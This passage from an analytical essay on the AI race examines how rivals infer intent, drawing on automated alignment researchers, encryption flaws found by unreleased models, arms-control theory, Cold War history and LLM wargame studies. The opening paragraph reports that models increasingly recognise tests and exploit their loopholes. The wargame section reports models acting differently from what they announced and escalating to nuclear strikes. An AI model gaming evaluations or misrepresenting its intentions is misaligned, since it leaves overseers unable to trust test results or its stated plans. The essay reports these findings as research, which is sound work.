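Internal use is the hardest activity to judge, since outsiders usually learn of it only when the developer chooses to tell them. Trustworthy test results would help, but they have become harder to produce. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. They also count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most efforts to manage the risks remain voluntary. Any company can publish a framework, so it becomes evidence of care only when outsiders can check that the company followed it even when it would have preferred not to.

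Most of these six signs follow from the single decision to work at the frontier, so a suspicious rival who treats each as separate evidence will become too mistrustful. Suppose, as with the data centre in the previous section, that each sign appears in nine in ten developers who would race regardless and in eight in ten of the others. An observer who starts with mistrust of 0.2 and treats the signs as independent will raise it to 0.34. If the signs always appear together, seeing six is no more informative than seeing one, and mistrust should rise only to 0.22. Intelligence agencies and company strategists who keep long lists of a rival's alarming activities are probably counting the same fact several times.

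### Automated alignment researchers

Safety research on frontier models is especially hard for rivals to interpret, because the tools that make AI safer can often be used to improve AI in general. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that do alignment research. The agents propose a training method and data for it, then try to improve a model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once without making it less capable. The study covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks, in which a user talks a model out of its safety training.

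Anthropic reports that agents running its model Claude found fixes for all ten failures without degrading the models' capabilities. On deception, they closed 85 percent of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 percent. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that the researchers had withheld from the agents, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had practised on.

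In an earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents research how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This stands in for the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI more capable than they are. After 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached 0.97 on a scale where 1 means the strong model does as well as one trained on correct answers. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

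Wen and colleagues give a careful reason for doing this: alignment has more promising ideas than people to pursue them. If AI is improving quickly, safety research that moves at human speed may fall behind. But a worried competitor would notice that little in the cycle of proposing a method, training a model, measuring the result and trying again is specific to safety. Someone could replace the deception benchmark with one for programming and keep much of the rest. Bengio and colleagues report that AI capabilities increasingly improve through techniques applied after a model's initial training, the stage at which the agents in the August study work.

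The agents might not be equally good at capability research. Deception and sycophancy were suitable targets partly because public benchmarks measure them, and some of the most valuable capability research may have no such benchmark. But a rival that knows only that a laboratory's agents have run thousands of hours of training experiments cannot tell what the experiments were meant to improve.

The best evidence would be a record of how many hours the agents spent on each of their goals. Published work is a partial substitute. Wen and colleagues released their code, so other researchers can check the result and use it. But publication does not reveal what else the agents have been doing, and it gives less careful developers a working design for an automated researcher.

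The August results also suggest a way to judge whether safety research needs frontier models. If fixes found on smaller models carry over to larger ones, a developer can do some of the work without building anything bigger, so it should have to explain why a particular project requires its newest system. This test is limited because a model 4.7 times larger may still be far from the frontier, some failures may appear only at the frontier, and the agents doing the research have to be capable models themselves.

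### Weaknesses in encryption

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about a discovery with more obvious military uses. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and are not an immediate threat to the public. They said the discovery does not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods.

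The companies give sensible reasons for testing models' cryptographic abilities. They want to know what the models can do before releasing them, and finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They add that cryptographers come to trust a system by repeatedly trying and failing to break it. They reported the weaknesses promptly to the American government, and brought forward their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

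A Chinese official could describe the same events differently. Two American companies have powerful models that no foreigner can examine. Those models have found ways to weaken encryption that is still in use, and the companies reported the discovery to the US government, whose National Security Agency (NSA) both protects American systems and intercepts foreign communications. Withholding the methods keeps them from criminals, but it also means that, as far as anyone else knows, only a small group of Americans can use them.

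Official announcements may have made this harder to interpret. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". On the same day, a notice from three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true, since a threat may be serious without being immediate, but anxious and relaxed readers could each find support for what they already believed.

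Some evidence favours the careful reading. The American government publicly urged a move to standards that people in any country can adopt, when a government that wanted to go on reading its rivals' messages would have done better to say nothing. But this evidence is weaker than it might seem. Two companies had found weaknesses independently within months, so officials may have expected a foreign laboratory to do so soon. As the companies remarked, American laboratories are not the only ones. A warning also does nothing to protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored. To settle the matter, a rival would have to know whether anyone exploited the weaknesses before the announcement, and an intelligence agency is unlikely to tell it.

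### The dead zone

Rivals who cannot tell what the other is doing could in principle agree to inspect each other's work. *Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, examines why states manage this with some technologies but not others. Nearly all military technology has civilian uses, and the paper measures how technologies vary in two respects.

"Distinguishability" here means how easily states can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which is not quite Jervis's distinction between offence and defence. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether they are developed and deployed differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. The harder the two versions are to tell apart, the more closely states have to monitor each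 other to catch a violation.

Their other variable is integration, meaning how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. Technologies spread further when they have many uses and each extra unit is cheap. Integration matters because an inspector who visits a site to check a widely used technology may also learn about weapons that no agreement covers, or trade secrets valuable to a foreign competitor.

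States can often cope with one of these problems. Nuclear technology is hard to classify as civilian or military, but it is not widely used, so governments have accepted intrusive inspections because an inspector in a power station learns little about a country's army. Aircraft and ships are everywhere, but their military versions are relatively easy to recognise, so states have been able to rely on their own intelligence or on limited visits. If a technology is both hard to classify and widely used, states need more inspection but are less willing to accept it, because inspectors would learn more about their other activities. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". They examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and found that arms control failed to emerge for almost every one in the dead zone, including drones, cyber weapons and space systems.

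Twenty-four cases cannot prove that the technology caused the failures, and judgements about how distinguishable something is are open to dispute. The pattern is still plausible, and Vaynman and Volpe make a good case in their later chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI belongs in the dead zone. Armed forces could retrain a commercial system for a new purpose in hours. AI can also remove some of the physical features that help outsiders recognise a warship, such as crew quarters, which a ship without a crew doesn't need. Inspectors checking how a country was using a general-purpose model would probably have to see the model's algorithms and training data and the country's plans for using it, which are what governments and companies most want to protect.

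The chapter also gives a reason not to treat the diagnosis as permanent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to help them survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground. This made the two easy to tell apart, although that was not the purpose. Governments could make military AI similarly easy to distinguish by requiring it to run on separate hardware or carry technical markers. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to enforce such rules.

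Separating military from civilian AI would not resolve every worry about a race. A company could train a superintelligence for purely commercial reasons and still skip the tests that might prevent a disaster. No visible hardware, such as a missile silo or a ship's hull, distinguishes a careful developer from a reckless one. Inspection would also risk exposing companies' secrets, since an auditor who looked closely enough to confirm that a developer was careful would see much of what its competitors would like to know.

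### The least visible stage

Outsiders can tell civilian from military work much more easily in some parts of AI than in others, so calling AI indistinguishable is too simple. Hickey estimated how well they could do this at each stage of developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie products such as ChatGPT.

Distinguishability is lowest at the start of development. Hickey rates algorithms very low, training data low, and computing power between low and medium. Computing power rates higher because it leaves physical traces. For example, only one company makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it has few customers, so outsiders can track where the machines go. Hickey rates software built on a finished model medium and the hardware that carries it into use high, since a missile with AI in its guidance system is still recognisably a missile.

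The more general a model is, the harder it also becomes for rivals to infer its developer's intent. Hickey contrasts general models with Aegis, an American missile defence system built to stop short- and medium-range missiles. According to Hickey, Vladimir Putin supported an American plan to deploy Aegis in the Black Sea in 2009 because it would not have worked well against Russia's missiles. These limits helped the United States show that its concern was Iran. A general model that had learned to track one kind of missile might be able to track others, so its owner would find it harder to reassure rivals in this way.

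Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks, makes this worse because it costs much less than the original training, so a developer can easily convert a civilian model to military use. But it also helps, because the data are more specific than the vast, miscellaneous collection used at first, and anyone allowed to inspect them would learn more about the developer's purpose.

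Hickey finds it somewhat reassuring that the inputs to AI (algorithms, data and computing power), though hard to interpret, are also the least threatening part militarily. This is reasonable if AI matters mainly as a part of weapons, since other states can wait until they see the weapons. It is much less reassuring to anyone who expects superintelligence to be decisive as soon as it exists. In that case the race is over the inputs themselves, and a rival would have to judge intentions at the stage where they are hardest to see.

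### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that arms control is unlikely to work for AI in general, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give, but argue that a project to build superintelligence would fall outside the dead zone. It would need the very largest data centres, filled with identifiable AI chips, and their construction would be easy to spot by satellite. The project would not be integrated into the economy, because nobody would be using its product until it succeeded. States could further reduce the risk to their secrets by keeping such projects away from the computers that run their military AI.

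Katzke and Futerman also think that monitoring could prevent a race even if it were far from perfect. In their illustrative game, each side gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Restraint is then the better choice as long as the chance that the rival is racing is below 0.89. This threshold is so high because they assume that winning a race is worth little more than tying one. With the most pessimistic payoffs in the previous section, the threshold would fall to 0.05, and monitoring would have to be excellent.

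Whether the project would stand out depends first on how superintelligence arrives. Katzke and Futerman picture a sudden leap produced by something like the Manhattan Project. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to spread through the economy as electricity did, with companies leading the way and no rival far behind. If superintelligence turns out to be a few versions beyond a model that millions of people already use, there may be no separate project to find. The data centre that trains it will also serve paying customers, so its existence will be poor evidence of hostile intent.

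Size must also remain a reliable clue. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their argument would weaken if developers could spread training across many smaller sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power required. Hickey rates algorithms as the hardest part of AI to read, and automated researchers may speed up their improvement. The agents described above worked on alignment rather than on cheaper training, so they are not direct evidence that the clue is disappearing. They do show that a developer can now do a good deal of useful research for the price of a used car, and that satellites would not detect it.

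Outsiders can know about an AI project without knowing what its models can do. Anyone could learn that OpenAI and Anthropic had large data centres, but the public did not know that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in encryption until the government and the companies chose to announce it.

Katzke and Futerman's claim is most convincing where states have already agreed on a limit. If an agreement bans training runs above a certain size, an outsider can identify a violation by finding a run that is too large, without knowing what its owners intend. Without such a limit, an outsider who finds a large data centre can tell that somebody is working at the frontier, but not whether they are being careful. The limit would also have to apply to ordinary commercial developers, because they do most of the frontier work and could otherwise build a superintelligence in the normal course of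 business.

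## Why do rivals misread each other's intent?

Much of what outsiders see of frontier AI work could reflect either care or recklessness, so their conclusions depend heavily on what they already believe. Even rivals who reason perfectly can therefore grow more afraid of each other. Real people also make errors of judgement, and political scientists have spent half a century studying which errors people make and whether those errors tend towards suspicion or trust.

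### How people explain a rival's behaviour

Jervis argued in his 1976 book that people know their own motives and assume that their rivals can see them too. In the autumn of 1950, for example, American troops crossed into North Korea and advanced towards the Chinese border. Officials in Washington had no plan to invade China and supposed that Chinese leaders understood this. Jervis concluded in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001) that Mao Zedong sent his army into the war because he believed that American troops so far north would menace China.

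People also tend to attribute a rival's hostile acts to its character and its friendly acts to pressure. When the Soviet Union announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, remarked that he would rather have those men standing guard than making atomic bombs. Ole Holsti's study of Dulles's statements, *The Belief System and National Images* (1962), found that Dulles regularly attributed Soviet concessions to weakness. Someone who reasons like this leaves the rival no way to show good intentions, because they take its threats as proof of hostility and its concessions as proof that pressure works.

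Dulles interpreted new evidence in the light of old beliefs, as everyone does. Jervis did not think this foolish. Nobody could make sense of a foreign government's speeches, budgets and troop movements without some theory of what it wants, and scientists rightly keep a good theory after one odd result. The mistake is to count evidence as support for a belief when it fits the opposite belief equally well. This mistake can make people complacent as well as suspicious. In 1973 Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike Israeli air bases, and until almost the day of the attack it believed Egypt's preparations for war were an exercise.

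Observers often see more planning in a rival's behaviour than there is. In December 1966, American bombers struck near Hanoi while Polish diplomats were trying to arrange secret peace talks. President Johnson had authorised the raids weeks earlier and bad weather had delayed them, but the North Vietnamese saw them as deliberate pressure. A large AI developer could easily give the same impression of planning if one team proposed a joint safety project just as another was recruiting the rival's best engineers.

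### Do the biases favour hawks?

In *Why Hawks Win* (2007), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon listed biases that psychologists had documented and reported that all of them favoured hawks, meaning advisers who prefer threats or force to concessions. For example, people are overconfident about winning and will gamble to avoid a certain loss. They also value a proposal less when it comes from an adversary. In one experiment, Jewish Israelis rated a peace plan written by their own government less favourably when told that Palestinians had written it. Kahneman and Renshon concluded that hawks' arguments persuade people more than they should, not that hawks are usually wrong.

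Discussion among a government's advisers may not correct these errors. Kertzer and colleagues tested this in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), using three tasks. One varied the number of deaths in a military incident and asked whether the other side had acted deliberately. The others tested whether participants gambled to avoid losses and whether they devalued an adversary's proposals. Participants decided alone, discussed the problem as equals in an online chatroom, or advised a leader who made the final decision. Neither kind of discussion significantly reduced the biases, according to *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). That paper also describes a 2024 experiment by Wayne and colleagues in which groups initially judged an adversary to be more resolved than individuals did, and then revised that judgement less when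 they received new information.

The evidence on blaming character is more mixed. *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution* (2006), Bertram Malle's meta-analysis of 173 studies, found almost no average tendency for people to explain their own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by character, as psychologists had long taught. The tendency did appear for bad events, and it reversed for good ones. Jervis's argument roughly depends on this pattern, since it concerns how people explain hostile and friendly acts. The results suggest that the bias is real but narrower than textbooks implied.

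Most participants in such experiments had little at stake and no files on the adversary, so the results do not show how often officials misjudge real rivals. They do suggest that meetings alone are unlikely to correct a biased reading of a rival's intent.

### Leaders and intelligence agencies

Different parts of a government can misread a rival in different ways because they look at different evidence. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo studied British judgements of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and the Carter and Reagan administrations' judgements of the Soviet Union. She found that leaders relied on vivid information, especially their own impressions of the people they met, and gave more weight to whatever suited their existing views. Intelligence agencies concentrated on the rival's military capabilities, which they had the staff and methods to count.

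Judging a rival's intent by personal impressions was not reliably better or worse than judging it by military strength. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed a man who could be relied upon once he had given his word, which proved disastrously wrong. Reagan also trusted his impressions, and his meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped persuade him, correctly, that Soviet aims had changed. American intelligence agencies were slower to accept this because the Soviet Union still had most of its weapons.

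The same split could easily develop around AI. Analysts can count a rival's chips and data centres, while executives and presidents remember how its leaders behaved when they met. Agreement between the two groups that the rival is dangerous adds little evidence if the executives formed their impression after reading the analysts' report.

### Is it safer to assume the worst?

Some scholars think it is a mistake to try to judge a rival's intentions at all. John Mearsheimer is the best-known advocate of offensive realism, the theory that great powers seek as much power as they can because nothing else will keep them safe. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he argued that no state can be certain what another intends. Analysts can count missiles, but intentions exist only in leaders' minds, and the next leader may have different ones. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*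 (2014), Rosato examined the evidence optimists rely on, such as a state's domestic politics, arms control agreements and membership of international bodies. He concluded that none of it reveals intentions reliably enough for a great power to be confident that another is benign.

The possibility that a rival's intentions will change matters more with AI. If winning the race to superintelligence brought a permanent advantage, the losers would have to trust the winner's current leaders and all their successors.

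Offensive realists are right that a developer can't be certain of a rival's intentions. But to decide how to respond, it only needs to estimate how likely the rival is to be hostile, and evidence can change that estimate without making it certain. Britain has submarines that could destroy American cities, yet American officials don't plan as though it might use them that way, which is hard to explain if intentions are unknowable.

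Assuming the worst can also leave a developer worse off. Suppose that one rival in five is hostile and the rest hold back, and that mutual restraint is worth 1 and mutual racing 0. If the first-strike advantage g and the loss from being left behind l are both 0.5, restraint has an expected value of 0.7 and racing 0.4, so a developer that treats every rival as hostile gives up 0.3. If g is 0.9 and l is 2, restraint is worth 0.4 and racing 0.72, so the developer does better by acting as though the rival were hostile, even though it probably isn't. These calculations leave out the effect on a benign rival, which may see the precautions and start racing itself.

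Organisations tend to be pessimistic about rivals because of their analysts' incentives. An analyst who misses a real threat may have to explain the mistake to a public inquiry, but few people lose their jobs for warning of a threat that never arrived. An analyst's warning is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and its readers should ask what the analyst would have written about a harmless rival.

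### Three misjudged weapons programmes

Governments have made expensive mistakes in both directions about what a rival was building.

| Programme | What outsiders believed | What was true | When they found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | From 1939, Allied scientists feared that Germany would get there first | By 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would come too late for the war | Late 1944, from captured papers |
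| Soviet long-range missiles | In 1958, American analysts thought there could be 500 by the early 1960s | In 1961 there were about four launchers | 1961, largely from satellite photographs |
| Soviet biological weapons | After the 1972 treaty, many in the West thought the Soviet Union was complying | The programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people | 1989 to 1992, from defectors and a Russian admission |

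The Allies were right about Hitler's aims but wrongly assumed that a hostile government with excellent physicists must be making rapid progress toward an atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb was a major reason the United States started the Manhattan Project to build its own, but the project continued after that fear had gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that Germany had given up, but almost no one else did. AI developers who race because of a rival may likewise find it hard to stop when they discover that the rival is far behind.

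The supposed Soviet lead in missiles became known as the missile gap. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting about Soviet missile production, which made his country look stronger and more threatening than it was. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave higher estimates than the army and navy. By September 1961 American intelligence had reduced its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, still several times the true number. John F. Kennedy had already campaigned on the gap and won the presidency, and his administration went on to build a much larger missile force than the Soviet one.

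The biological weapons case shows the danger of trusting too much. The 1972 convention banning these weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned for the ban, found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. In 1994 Meselson's team showed that the anthrax had come from the plant.

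The Soviet side had made the opposite error, suspecting a rival that had kept its promise. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues believed the United States was secretly continuing the programme that President Nixon had ended in 1969. Alibek changed his mind only after touring American sites in 1991.

These cases are famous because the judgements were so wrong, which makes them a poor guide to how often governments err. They do suggest what kind of evidence corrects an error. Satellites can photograph the large launch sites that missiles need. A laboratory for biological weapons looks much like one for vaccines, so governments had to learn the truth from people who had worked inside. A huge training run resembles the missile sites, but a rival might learn of better algorithms or skipped safety tests only from an employee who talks.

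### The Cold War with the archives open

Even years of access to a rival's secret files may not settle what it wanted. When Jervis asked in 2001 whether the Cold War had been a security dilemma, historians could read many Soviet documents that had been closed to Western leaders. He reasoned that in a true security dilemma, both sides would have regretted the conflict and welcomed ways to stabilise the status quo, and each would have expanded only where it thought its safety required it. Behaviour alone could not show whether these conditions held, because fear and ambition can produce the same hostile act. He pointed out that if behaviour were enough, states would presumably recognise a security dilemma while they were in one.

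Archival evidence has complicated even the episodes that seemed clearest. Western leaders took North Korea's attack on the South in 1950 as evidence that Stalin would run high risks to expand. It now seems that he approved it only because he was convinced the United States would not resist. Whether the Cuban missile crisis was a security dilemma depends on how far back one traces the motives. At first it looks like one, since each superpower wanted to keep the other in check and the Americans had misjudged the pace of Soviet missile production. Later scholarship indicated that Khrushchev also wanted the missiles to press the West over Berlin, an offensive aim. But he cared about Berlin largely for defensive reasons, since he wanted to prop up East Germany and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands.

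Jervis thought Stalin would have been extremely hard to reassure. Stalin took opportunities in Iran, Turkey and Korea but mostly held back where he expected strong resistance. He also needed foreign enemies to justify repression at home. His successors were less frightened, but they believed that history was moving towards communism and that they had a duty to help it along, so an offer to preserve the status quo had little appeal to them.

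The United States would gladly have accepted such a freeze, but its leaders thought the world too unstable for one to last, so they tried to reduce Soviet influence wherever they could. Jervis writes that "it was fear that motivated the United States to seek gains", but from Moscow these efforts were hard to distinguish from expansion.

He concluded that the Cold War was at root a clash of social systems, and that even the best diplomacy probably could not have ended it before the Soviet Union changed. But he also found security dilemmas within it. From the mid-1960s, each side pursued nuclear superiority mainly because it feared inferiority. The Soviet army in Europe was set up to attack, which forced Western leaders to assume the worst, although there is no sign that Soviet leaders seriously considered an unprovoked invasion after 1950. A defensive posture would have made both sides safer,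 but few civilian leaders in Moscow knew much about the military's plans.

The diagnosis matters partly because reassurance cannot resolve some security dilemmas. Jervis calls a dilemma "deep" when both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but technology, shifting power or their own demands make that safety unattainable. If each side feels secure only with the larger army, they cannot both feel secure, however well they understand each other. Two AI developers who each believed that safety required a lead over the other would be in the same position.

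Jervis also warned that the security dilemma diagnosis is attractive because it blames no one. People who want rivals to cooperate on AI should therefore be wary of it, while people who profit from the rivalry may be tempted to reject it. Judging by the Cold War, it makes sense to ask whether the diagnosis fits each part of a rivalry separately, since two sides with incompatible ambitions may still have a common interest in calming a particular arms race.

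### Would AI advisers read intent better?

In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept it. CNN reported the incident in September, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). The model's mistake about the cargo would also have misled anyone judging China's intentions.

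AI models might judge a rival's intent better than people do, since they can read far more than an analyst and have no career to protect or election to win. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) agrees that models can process more information faster, but lists interpreting an adversary's intentions among the tasks that require human insight and empathy. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, fear that AI would amplify human blind spots in a crisis and overwhelm leaders with information.

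In the most detailed test, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention, and then chose an action that could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which Payne scored as 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of the options, not their scores.

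The forecasts were fairly good on average, with Claude's missing by 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate aggression and Gemini to overestimate it, while Claude's errors nearly cancelled out, so the choice of adviser could change how hostile a rival appeared. The worst failures came in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained when it had unlimited time, and its opponents came to rely on this. In one game, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings as a bluff just before GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear attack.

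Some of the errors resemble those Jervis described in people. Claude often went further than it had announced, apparently on purpose, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control. The game also included accidents that made some nuclear-level moves more extreme than the player had chosen, and only that player could see that an accident had occurred. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that one had been unintended. The opponents treated them as signs of aggressive character. Payne calls this a textbook attribution error, but supports the claim with quotations rather than a count. An opponent that saw only the move also had little reason to suspect an accident.

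Recognising a spiral did not reliably stop it. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a coming attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it described a dangerous spiral but then escalated massively to avoid looking weak. No model in any game chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Attacks came even earlier in a simpler experiment. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play 320 games in which each player repeatedly chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game.

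| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Two players who could exchange messages | 42.5% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players, known length of ten rounds | 100% |

In the basic version, nearly all the attacks came in the first round, before either player had seen the other act. Messages helped even though the game had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, because the players did not know when it would end and so could gain by keeping the peace.

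Neither experiment can show whether a model would recognise a benign rival. Chupilkin told the players that the best outcome was to attack while the other did nothing, so they were not security seekers. In Payne's games, one side's gain was the other's loss. Suspicion was often correct in both experiments, so a model that assumed the worst was not necessarily misreading its rival.

Zhu and colleagues come closer to testing how a model interprets intent. They gave GPT-4o the same three tasks that Kertzer and colleagues had given people. When it answered as an individual, it reproduced the direction of all three human biases, including the tendency to treat harm as intended. It also reproduced the direction of the human results in five of six comparisons between groups. But in the main tests they asked it to imitate particular survey respondents, and a model that imitates people well should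 share their biases. A model asked for its best judgement as an adviser might do better.

An AI model's advice would be a problem if it changed each time someone asked, whichever way it leaned. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios, running every version five times. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of prompts. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear threat or strike on some runs and something milder on others. The models chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States in otherwise identical situations. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because real states have different nuclear doctrines and the study had no human answers for comparison. They also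 varied the country receiving the advice rather than its rival, so the study does not show whether models find some countries' behaviour more suspicious than others'.

The wording of a scenario also affects how language models respond. All eight models in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion. An official who already distrusts a rival will probably describe it to a model in distrustful terms, and may then mistake the model's reply for independent confirmation. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that wargames using language models should not inform policy without a safety case that others can audit, and that for now they should be used to expose the models' own failures.

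Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies and may judge intent better, but this is hard to test with well-known historical cases. A model given the evidence that American analysts had in 1958 and asked how many missiles the Soviet Union would build could draw on its training data, which includes the outcome. A fair test needs cases whose answers are known to the examiners but absent from the training data, such as those in recently declassified files. It should also include rivals who turned out to be harmless, because a model that always predicts hostility would score well on a test that included only wars.

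## Do AI companies misread one another?

Some of the AI companies' private emails became public because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, sued it in 2024 and both sides released old correspondence to support their case. Historians waited much longer, for decades, to read what Soviet officials had written about the West. The emails show how much OpenAI's founders feared Google. A few years after they were written, some of OpenAI's staff came to distrust its leaders enough to leave and start Anthropic.

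### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory working towards AGI, in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk was more alarmed, telling colleagues in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

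Musk had little evidence for this. He had invested in DeepMind and knew its co-founder, Demis Hassabis. His legal complaint describes an argument in which Larry Page, Google's co-founder, dismissed the danger that machines might replace people. That was a fair reason to worry about Page, who controlled Google. But DeepMind's founders apparently shared some of the worry, since they had made Google agree to an ethics board as a condition of the sale and later spent years seeking more independence from the company. Musk relied on personal impressions, as Yarhi-Milo found political leaders do.

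OpenAI's arrival put pressure on DeepMind immediately. As OpenAI prepared to announce itself in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits "to try to kill it". Musk soon urged OpenAI to pay more.

OpenAI's founders wanted to stop Google from dominating AI, but they ended up giving it a strong reason to hurry. Google had built capable chatbots but kept them from the public, partly out of caution and partly to protect its reputation and search business. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, seven years after its founding, Google's management declared a "code red", rushed out a competing chatbot and merged its two main AI laboratories.

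The founders also came to fear each other. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk on behalf of himself and his co-founder Greg Brockman. They agreed with Musk that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and said it would therefore be a bad idea to give Musk enough control of OpenAI to become a dictator himself. Musk left the board a few months later and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

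### Anthropic and the distrust of OpenAI

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI until the end of 2020, when he left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that the disagreement was about how to build powerful AI carefully, and denied the common story that they left because they objected to OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He also said that people who disagree with someone else's vision do better to pursue their own than to keep arguing.

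This group had far better evidence than Musk had about DeepMind, because they had worked with the people they distrusted. But they had also lost an internal argument, which may have made them judge their opponents more harshly. Later events partly supported their distrust. OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman in 2023 for not being "consistently candid", and Jan Leike, who helped lead its work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in 2024 saying that safety had taken a back seat to products. Yet OpenAI had also held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 and spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, so an outsider could reasonably have considered the company either careful or careless.

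Anthropic at first tried not to speed up the race. By its own account, it had a working version of Claude in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. A year later, according to TechCrunch, it was telling investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". By September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) was describing Anthropic as the company winning the race, with preparations under way to sell shares to the public.

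### The argument for staying at the frontier

Both companies justified competing in much the same way. They argued that someone would build powerful AI anyway, and that only those at the frontier could study the most dangerous systems, set an example that others follow and get governments to listen. A careful company should therefore be at the frontier, they reasoned, because someone worse would otherwise take its place. OpenAI's 2018 charter said that advocating safety would not be enough and that the company had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities".

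In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's approach a "Race to the Top". When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. He adds that this works best for the leading company, though being ahead "also accelerates the field".

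That admission matters because a newcomer changes the race for everybody. Suppose that the newcomer has a probability p of building superintelligence first, that the risk of disaster is r if an existing company gets there first and a lower r′ if the newcomer does, and that the added competition raises every company's risk by d. The newcomer makes the world safer only if:

p(r − r′) > d

If p is 0.25, r is 20 percent and r′ is 10 percent, the left side is 2.5 percentage points. A newcomer half as dangerous as its rivals would still do harm if its arrival made everyone more than 2.5 points riskier. Amodei in effect argues that d is small or even negative, because a good example improves other companies' practices more than competition worsens them.

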